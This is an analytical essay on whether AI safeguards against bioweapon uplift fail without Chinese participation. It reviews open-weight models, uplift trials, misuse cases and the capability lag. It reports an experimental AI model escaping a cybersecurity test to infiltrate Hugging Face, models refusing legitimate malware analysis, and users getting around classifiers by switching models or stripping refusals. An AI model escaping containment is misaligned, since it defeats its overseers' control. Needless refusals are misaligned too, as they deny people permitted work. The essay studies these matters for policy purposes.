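# Can frontier AI governance work without China? The case of AI help with biological weapons

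## What does the argument say, and what would count as China taking part?

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and international arrangements that aim to limit the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. American companies build the strongest of these models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. A common objection to American rules is that they cannot work unless China accepts them too. The usual example is that if an American model refuses to help someone make a biological weapon, that person can ask a Chinese model.

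How much force the example has depends partly on a technical matter, namely who holds the model that the person is asking.

### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the file private, and customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers or those of a cloud firm. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most powerful systems this way. An open-weight model is one whose file the developer publishes, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device, and that most of the capable ones are Chinese,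 including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who holds an account. They usually combine several of these so that one failure does not leave the model unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy as defence in depth. Biological risk has been a main reason for adding safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

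Most of the layers disappear when someone downloads the weights. Filters, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers and are not in the file. Trained refusal is in the file, but whoever has the file can train the model further to remove it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that removing the built-in controls takes only minutes in some cases. A developer that learns its hosted model is dangerous can tighten the filters or shut the model off, but it cannot do this for copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that released weights "cannot be withdrawn".

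Leaving dangerous material out of training holds up somewhat better, because a downloaded model cannot reproduce material it was never trained on. Someone could still try to train it on that material later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the durable removal of dangerous knowledge from open models as a research priority, along with tests of whether retraining brings it back. Nearly everything a developer can do about misuse of an open-weight model therefore has to happen before release.

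### The five premises

Spelled out, the biological example has five premises and a conclusion.

1. AI gives real uplift to someone seeking a biological weapon. (Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the internet and other ordinary sources.)
2. Safeguards on American and allied systems withhold that uplift.
3. Chinese systems of similar ability are within reach and will give it.
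4. People whom the American and allied systems refuse will switch. (This is substitution: a person refused by one system gets the same help from another.)
5. Nothing else makes up the loss.

*Conclusion:* safety measures for frontier models fail without China.

Premises 1 and 2 assume much of what supporters of safety measures believe. If AI gives no real uplift, American safeguards have nothing to withhold, whether or not China takes part. If American safeguards are easy to get past, the first problem is in the United States. They do fail to some extent. In tests described in the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Someone who doubts either premise therefore has a separate argument against relying on safeguards, one that doesn't involve China. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*,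 comes close to doubting premise 1. He thinks biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI helps with their design without making them easy to use.

Premise 3 combines two claims, that a capable Chinese system is available and that it will comply. There is little doubt that Chinese models are available in general. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, a September 2026 article for *Scientific American*, Hall cites a figure from the software organisation Mozilla that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. But popularity is no guide to how much knowledge of dangerous biology a model contains. A hosted Chinese model's compliance depends on the safeguards the company keeps running, while an open-weight model's compliance depends largely on the user, who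 can strip out the refusals.

The word "Chinese" in premise 3 is also somewhat questionable. Amodei wrote in July that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk of misuse wherever they come from. Meta and the start-up Reflection AI offer American ones, and MacCarthy complains that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out both American and Chinese open-weight models. A sufficiently capable American open-weight model would create the same gap, and the US government could act on it without China's agreement.

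Premise 4 is a prediction about behaviour, and at least one case of substitution is well documented. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated, American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model. Switching was evidently easy for the investigators, but they were skilled, had a legitimate purpose and were working with computer code. A novice who wants a pathogen and fears the police may behave differently.

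People tend to leave premise 5 unstated. An attacker needs materials and laboratory work as well as advice, and some defences target those needs. For example, in DNA synthesis screening, firms that make DNA to order check who their customers are and what they order. If such defences are good enough, a person who is refused help elsewhere and then gets it from a Chinese model gains less than the argument assumes.

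### A strong version and a weak one

"Fail" in the conclusion can mean that safety measures without China achieve nothing (the strong version) or that they achieve much less than they would with China (the weak version). Let *B* be the reduction in risk if every capable system had good safeguards, and let *s* be the share of that reduction lost because some systems lack them. The remaining reduction is (1 − *s*)*B*. In the strong version, *s* equals 1, and in the weak version, *s* is large but less than 1.

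The strong version treats AI misuse as a weakest-link problem, in which everyone is only as well protected as the least careful participant. This requires premises 3 to 5 to hold almost without exception. Every refused person who matters must switch to another model, the help there must be as good, and no other defence may catch any of them. The premises must also hold at all times, but there is a capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching an ability and an open-weight or Chinese model matching it. During this lag, premise 3 is false for anything that only the newest models can do. The *International AI Safety Report* put the lag for open-weight models at less than a year in November 2025.

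People who argue this way often appeal to marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what is already available from other models and sources. If a Chinese model already gives some piece of help, an American model that also gives it adds little risk, so an American safeguard against it removes little. This reasoning is sound, but it has to be applied to each ability separately, and a conclusion about last year's abilities may not hold for this year's.

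MacCarthy rejects an argument close to the strong version, that safety controls on open-weight models would be "pointless" because bad actors will strip them out. He replies that being able to remove a safety feature is a poor reason never to install it. He compares bans on dangerous models to gun laws, which he thinks save lives even though some people break them. The comparison is not exact, since files, unlike guns, can be copied for free, but it does show why treating an imperfect barrier as no barrier is a mistake. Lewis states a weak version that concerns treaties rather than safeguards: an AI agreement that leaves China out is "of limited value".

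The choice of version matters a great deal for policy. If *s* were 1, an American safeguard that imposed any burden at all would not be worth keeping. If *s* is, say, 0.7, whether to keep the safeguard depends on how large a burden it imposes and how bad the remaining danger is, and the argument about China does not establish either.

### The same premises, used for opposite ends

Opponents of domestic rules were citing China well before Chinese models were this good. In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made AI companies liable if someone used their tools to cause severe harm, for instance by releasing a biological weapon. An open letter from entrepreneurs and researchers warned that the bill would let "places like China take the lead", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke recounted in the Taipei Times that September. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill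 the same month. The investor Marc Andreessen had already argued in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was China winning. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". Both the essay and the advertisement appear in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

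*Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports two similar, more recent statements, both made on 13 September 2026. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium on AI and said that hasty regulation would mean "we will lose the race to China". Trump played down the warnings about AI and said he wanted to keep the American lead.

Johnson's argument is related but separate. Johnson worries that rules will slow American companies and China will overtake them, which is a claim about the harm rules do. The five premises are about whether rules work at all, and they could be true even if American companies stayed ahead. The two arguments often appear together and are easy to confuse.

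In Hall's article, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, comes much closer to the five premises. He argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable abilities. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, makes the same case against a ban on open-weight models, saying that law-abiding American companies would obey it and bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. Stoica and Peng are both talking about misuse in general, which includes help with biological weapons.

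Others start from similar premises and conclude that Washington needs a deal. On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. He also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and said Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Amodei argued in July that safety testing has to be global to be effective, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board", and that limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it serves China as well. MacCarthy, who rejects the claim that controls are pointless, in August also called for cooperation with China, because American law cannot easily reach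 companies and computers abroad. Goldsmith's *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on 24 September, argue for cooperation on biological risks specifically.

Both uses are consistent with the five premises. The premises imply that American safeguards are less useful when Chinese systems lack them, which could be a reason either to drop the safeguards or to try to extend them. The two camps mostly disagree about how burdensome domestic rules are and whether Beijing would keep a bargain. Commercial interests also play a part. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that urged Washington in July not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), while critics accused Anthropic of wanting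 a ban to protect its business, which Amodei denies. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that technology executives say China leaves them no choice but to race, when the strongest pressure seems to come from one another.

### Four degrees of participation

"Without China" could refer to at least four things China might do or fail to do, and the argument's conclusion changes with each.

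The most demanding form of participation is a binding agreement, in which both governments accept stated limits and some means of enforcing them. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes such a pact, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and thinks it could work without trust. Lewis is doubtful. He thinks a formal agreement needs few participants, who share a sense of threat and agree that it calls for action. He sees little interest in such an agreement at present. By this standard, "without China" means only that Beijing has not signed anything, and Chinese regulators and companies might still be doing a great deal.

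Informal coordination requires less. It consists of talks between officials, exchanges between technical experts, common testing practices and an emergency phone line. Some of this exists. According to Brookings, China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China. Without such coordination, each side would have to guess what the other had found in its own models, and a warning about a dangerous release might arrive late or never.

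China could also take parallel action, limiting its AI systems for its own reasons without any understanding with the United States. A government that fears an epidemic or an attack at home has a motive to act whatever the Americans do. In 2024, China already had rules that required generative AI developers to pass safety tests and tell the government how they trained their algorithms, as Thorbecke described in the Taipei Times, though some of the testing checked conformity with socialist values. Strict rules can therefore still miss the biological danger. "Without China" here means that Chinese law does not address that danger, which is a much stronger condition than the absence of a treaty.

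Finally, Chinese companies may act voluntarily. A company can train its models to refuse, keep dangerous biology out of the training data, or withhold a particular model's weights. Goldsmith writes that many laboratories abroad have not committed to the standards that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for biological risk. China would be absent in the full sense that premise 3 requires only if no Chinese company took effective precautions and no law made them do so.

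Premise 3 is about how Chinese systems behave, and a diplomatic failure is at best indirect evidence of that. A single company that withholds a dangerous model does more to make the premise false than a communiqué that changes no model. Even a binding agreement would mainly govern models that developers have yet to release, because none of the four degrees of participation can control weights already on thousands of private computers.

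## How much does AI help someone trying to make a biological weapon?

Which AI systems refuse to help matters only if their help would be useful. Researchers have been testing premise 1, that AI gives real uplift, since 2024, and the results depend heavily on what they measure. AI makes people much better at answering questions about dangerous biology and somewhat better at writing plans. In the largest laboratory trial so far, people with AI were no more likely to finish the work than people without it. But that trial used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic thinks its newest models could help trained biologists considerably more.

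### Where information is the obstacle

A biological attack has roughly five stages. A chatbot mainly supplies information, so it helps most at the stages where the attacker lacks information.

| Stage | Main obstacle | What an AI model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Very few people want to cause mass death | Little directly, though a project that looks feasible may tempt more people |
| Planning | Information, and the judgement to use it | A good deal: finding, explaining and comparing published work |
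| Obtaining materials | Access, money and suppliers' checks | Some: knowing what the work requires |
| Laboratory work | Practical skill, equipment and time | Instructions, and advice when something fails |
| Release | Unpredictable results and little chance to practise | Some advice, which the attacker can hardly test |

People argue most about the laboratory stage. An AI model can supply written instructions, but much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pick up by practising or watching and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Release is a separate difficulty. Lewis thinks biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, which would make release the main obstacle. NTI likewise calls them unpredictable and slow compared with other weapons.

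An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. If someone has a 90% chance of planning well and a 2% chance of getting through the laboratory work, perfect planning advice would raise the overall chance by only a ninth. Help that raised the laboratory figure to 4% would double it. AI could therefore help a lot with planning without making a successful attack much more likely.

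AI could also matter without discovering anything new. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that AI may only need to reduce the expertise required to use existing capabilities. For example, a general-purpose model can suggest which specialised biological program suits a job, explain how to run it, and translate inputs and outputs that aren't in ordinary language. This might let someone use software they could never have used alone.

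### Tests with questions

The easiest way to look for uplift is to give a model a fixed set of questions and compare its score with that of experts. The best-known set in this field, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on questions in their own specialties. Models have improved since. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the model scored 57.4% on the test, compared with 48.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.1% for experts.

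These scores describe the model alone. Uplift is how much the model improves what a person can do, and measuring it requires a control group of similar people who do the same tasks without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports such a study. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer tasks, typically one each. Some had AI and the internet, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI scored higher than the experts.

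That is a large effect, even allowing for the small number of people. But the novices did all the work on a computer, so they didn't have to handle materials without spilling or contaminating them. They also did worse with the AI than the AI did alone, so they evidently didn't get all the help it could give. They would presumably get even less in a laboratory, where the model cannot do the work for them.

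### Trials with written plans

Planning trials come closer to an actual attack. Participants write a plan for part of an attack, and experts grade it. The first two such trials, both from early 2024, found very little benefit from AI.

In the earlier study from RAND, an American policy research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people, both experts and novices, plan attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The differences in scores were small and not statistically significant, and plans made with one of the two models scored slightly lower than plans made with the internet alone. The participants used the public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so the results partly reflect the models' safeguards rather than the information they could provide.

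OpenAI avoided that problem by giving its participants a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. It recruited 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. These gains weren't statistically significant either. Both studies used models far behind today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

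Anthropic's May 2025 trial got a clearer result. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of its review of AI companies' safety practices, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps. Anthropic reported a 2.53-fold improvement in scores with its best model.

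This result has a few weaknesses. With so few people in each group, one or two unusually able participants could move the average a good deal. A mark on a grading scheme is also a poor stand-in for the chance that a plan would work, because a plan can collect most of the marks and still contain a fatal mistake. In an earlier Anthropic trial, which the company described in March 2025, even the highest-scoring plan had errors that would have led to failure. Still, Anthropic at least ran a trial and published the result. The institute's review listed none for the six other companies it covered, including China's DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. (It also listed none for OpenAI, so the 2024 study evidently did not count.)

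Anthropic turned on stricter protections against helping with weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 that month. It has since described this as a precaution, taken because scores had risen enough to cause concern, though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

The 2026 planning trials mostly tested trained people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, describes two of these trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. The two trials involved 33 biologists with doctorates. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference.

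Virology plans made with Mythos Preview still had an average of 4.3 critical failures each, according to *RSP Evaluations*. The average had risen from 5.6 with Opus 4.5 to 6.6 with Opus 4.6, so newer models have not improved steadily on this measure. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. Anthropic also asked experts to probe Mythos Preview and rate how much it helped. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, the median rating was 2 out of 4, and no expert chose the highest.

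All these numbers come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and it isn't obvious which way that biases them. Anthropic has a commercial reason to find its models safe enough to sell, but its critics say it also gains from making AI sound dangerous. Independent trials with trained people would be stronger evidence.

### Trials in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on novices. The research group Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and the foundation Sentinel Bio. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind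 and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the people who checked their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The study's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so this measure showed no sign that AI helped.

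The trial is also weak evidence against uplift, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. So they also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the fact. They estimated that AI had about a 1.4-fold effect on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 (AI makes things worse) to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

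The AI group did better more consistently on other measures. The researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each of 21 steps. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in success rates on this task was statistically significant.

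One reason the models didn't help more, even though they beat experts on written questions, is that they made mistakes novices could not catch. In one task they often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. People who used AI more did no better in the cell task than people who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

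The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. AI could also help with those parts, so their omission does not necessarily make the result more reassuring. Models have improved since the trial, and Hong and colleagues caution against reading their figures as an estimate of the worst case. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would resolve much of the uncertainty.

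The other laboratory trial with a control group is much smaller. In 2025 Romero-Severson and colleagues compared ten novices, with and without AI, as they tried to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. The novices did somewhat better with AI, but with only ten people the difference was far from statistically significant.

### Novices and trained people

Much of the public worry is about novices. The Belfer Center at Harvard, for example, imagines an attack by "an individual with minimal training, only determination and technology". Such a person would most likely fail with or without AI, judging by the evidence from 2025.

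AI help for trained people is probably the greater concern. Unlike the novices, they know enough to ask precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong. They also already have the hands-on skill that a chatbot can't supply. OpenAI's 2024 study offers weak evidence for this concern, since the experts gained more than the students.

A modest uplift for people who are already close to succeeding can add more risk than a large uplift for people who are far from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 malicious novices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If AI makes each of them five times as likely to succeed, the overall chance of an attack rises by 0.4 percentage points. If five malicious experts each have a 1 in 100 chance, and AI makes each of them only 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance rises by about 2 points, five times as much. The true numbers are unknown.

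Anthropic's assessments have moved in the same direction. The company uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The second concerns new kinds of weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as past the first threshold but not the second. It called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons.

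Anthropic treats its model as having crossed the first threshold, meaning it could help people with basic training make known weapons. This is somewhat at odds with the laboratory trial, in which novices with AI did no better than novices without it. The models are a year apart, which may explain the difference, but it is more likely that Anthropic's classification is a precaution. Anthropic acts as if the model has crossed the threshold because it cannot show otherwise. That is a sensible rule for deciding on safeguards, but it does not measure uplift.

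The evidence on trained people consists mostly of written plans and a developer's judgement. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of how AI affects experts' work in the laboratory. This is the biggest gap in the research, because experts are probably the first people AI could make dangerous.

### What companies have caught

Trials can show how AI could help an attacker, but not whether anyone is trying to use it that way. Almost nothing was public about real attempts until September 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which biologists had used Claude for research that could support weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It said the people were working scientists and that it was not claiming they intended harm.

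In the first case, Anthropic's classifiers (automatic filters that screen requests) blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military research institute alter a virus in ways that might make it more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a reselling platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer also set it up to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. This is the substitution that premise 4 predicts, although the users were professional virologists rather than novices.

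In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that they gave limited and mostly clerical help, in tasks such as data analysis and study design.

In the other three cases the safeguards stopped little or nothing. A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on a dangerous family of viruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. The last two cases involved toxins. Anthropic says this work went ahead largely unimpeded "by design", because the classifiers are meant to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic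 potential. It says this research was on new compounds that could also become medicines. In one of these cases, the researcher asked Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in official progress reports.

Anthropic mostly could not judge users' intent. According to NTI, it combined technical signs, such as whether the work involved a pathogen with pandemic potential, with social ones, such as the type of institution and whether users hid who or where they were. None of these signs is conclusive. Concealment is especially weak evidence, because anyone using Claude from an unsupported region has to hide their location, whatever they are working on. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way". The newspaper's article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological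 weapons*, reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate and chose to err on the side of caution.

Even scientists working on a biological weapon may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

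Google has reported one case, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September. NTI describes the incident as a user trying to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. By that description, the user's intent was clearer than in any of Anthropic's cases. But Anthropic reasons that users with obvious intent are often unsophisticated, and wanting a guide is very different from being able to follow one.

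These cases do little to establish uplift. Anthropic says it does not take them as evidence that Claude's help poses an imminent biological threat. They are better evidence of demand. The company found roughly 35 separate research efforts in a 30-day sweep of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, so they also provide little evidence of how much those models could help the same people.

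The documented users were mostly trained scientists with laboratories and, in several cases, state support, whereas arguments about China usually give the example of a lone individual looking for a weapon. Scientists with these resources would gain more from AI than a novice would, but they also need it less.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics about premise 1 argue that the information is already public, but attackers lack the skill and equipment to use it. They also argue that very few people want to cause an epidemic, and that when researchers gave novices in a laboratory the best AI available, they did no better than novices without it.

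The better trials already account for the objection that AI only repeats public information, because their control groups had the internet. Novices with AI were still four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI, compared with 0.37 without it. AI evidently helps people find, understand and combine public information. Some of the more alarming evidence lacks this comparison. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) discusses New York Times tests in which public chatbots gave biosecurity experts strikingly detailed suggestions about pathogens. An expert knows what to ask and can fill in what is missing, so we can learn little from tests like these about what a novice would get from AI, or what the same expert could have found without it.

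The sceptics' best argument is that the work requires tacit skill, but the laboratory trial supports this less than its headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell task to be difficult because it relies on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. The novices failed at other tasks, including one in which the models gave wrong sequences and materials. Such errors of information are the kind most likely to disappear as models improve.

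RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* is much less sceptical than RAND's 2024 study. It draws on long conversations with three models from 2024, one of them open-weight, and concludes that these models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. It also rates their guidance as accurate. The conclusion looks too strong for novices, because an attacker needs more than accurate guidance, and the novices of 2025 mostly failed even with newer models. It is more plausible for someone who already has laboratory skills.

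Few people want to carry out a biological attack, and this is probably the main reason such attacks are so rare. It limits the number of attacks but not how much harm one could do. AI may also lead more people to try, since some who would never start a hopeless project might start one that a chatbot made look feasible. There is no good evidence on how many such people there are.

### How much uplift is enough?

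Let *r* be the yearly chance of a serious human-caused outbreak without AI, and let *m* be the factor by which AI without safeguards multiplies it. AI then adds (*m* − 1)*r* to the risk. Safeguards on AI could remove at most this amount, so it is an upper limit on *B*, the benefit of having good safeguards on every capable system.

A trial covers only some of the stages, so the uplift it measures differs from the factor *m*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough idea of how the two relate. The institute asked subject experts and people with strong forecasting records what they would conclude if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so they thought most of the laboratory uplift would be lost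 at other stages. These are opinions, and in a companion survey similar people overestimated how many novices would succeed in the original trial. The upper end of that trial's range for mid-2025 models was only about 2.6-fold.

Still, safeguards can be worth having even if the uplift is less than fivefold. Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.5% a year and that an outbreak would kill a million people. The expected toll without AI is 5,000 deaths a year. If AI doubled the risk, it would add another 5,000, and if it raised the risk by a tenth, it would add 500. Five hundred expected deaths a year would justify a filter that inconveniences some biologists, but they would be a much weaker reason to halt AI development or to make large concessions to get China to sign an agreement.

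Evidence from mid-2025 supports only a small value of *m* for novices, possibly 1. For trained people using 2026 models, *m* is probably higher, though nobody has measured it in the laboratory. If only the latest models give trained people significant help, a Chinese system would have to match those models, not last year's, to provide the help that American safeguards withhold.

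## Can the same help be had from a Chinese system?

Chinese systems can provide most of the help that written tests can measure, some months after American systems can. On one general index, the best downloadable Chinese model of December 2026 was about as capable as the best public American model of early September. Chinese models also beat human experts by a wide margin on questions about dangerous pathogens, and they refuse direct requests for dangerous help much less often than the strictest American models. However, many American models answer such requests too, and the hardest part of the problem comes from open weights, whichever country publishes them.

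### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of the capability lag come from giving many models the same tests and finding how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made this comparison on 3 December with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leading Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. Anthropic had since released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

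The lag depends a good deal on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Several other leading open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and notes that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This is the right comparison for the biological argument, since an attacker cannot use an unreleased model.

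The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 15 sets of tests, using a method from school examinations. It assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), so a model has an even chance when its ability equals the question's difficulty. Each extra 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points ahead would succeed about 91% of the time.

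CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used this method to rate GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. In May, according to the news site Signal and Syntax, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on the research organisation Epoch AI's own index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models from all countries have lagged by an average of only four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla.

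The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can deliberately prepare a model for a public test, or let the test's questions slip into the training data. GLM-5.2 may be an example. Z.ai claimed that its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. When CAISI ran a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7.

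A lag of three to eight months seems a fair estimate for late 2026. The private tests are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work, so the lag for such work may be towards the upper end.

### Is the lag the same in biology?

These figures average over many subjects. CAISI's formula gives each model a single ability score, so it cannot show that a model is good at biology but poor at programming. When CAISI analysed hacking skills separately, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026, a lag of four months rather than six. The ranking of Chinese models also changes with the subject. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in hacking tests by CAISI and its British counterpart, but GLM-5.2 did better on virology questions.

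Those virology scores come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American start-up Reflection AI published in November with its first open-weight model, Beam. Reflection gave four sets of biology questions to Beam and 12 other open-weight models, eight of them Chinese. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Subject of the questions | Human experts | Best Chinese model | Beam |
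|---|---|---|---|
| Routine molecular biology | 33 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | 48.5 |
| Advanced research problems | 14 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | 37.9 |
| Laboratory work with viruses | 21.1 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) | 52 |
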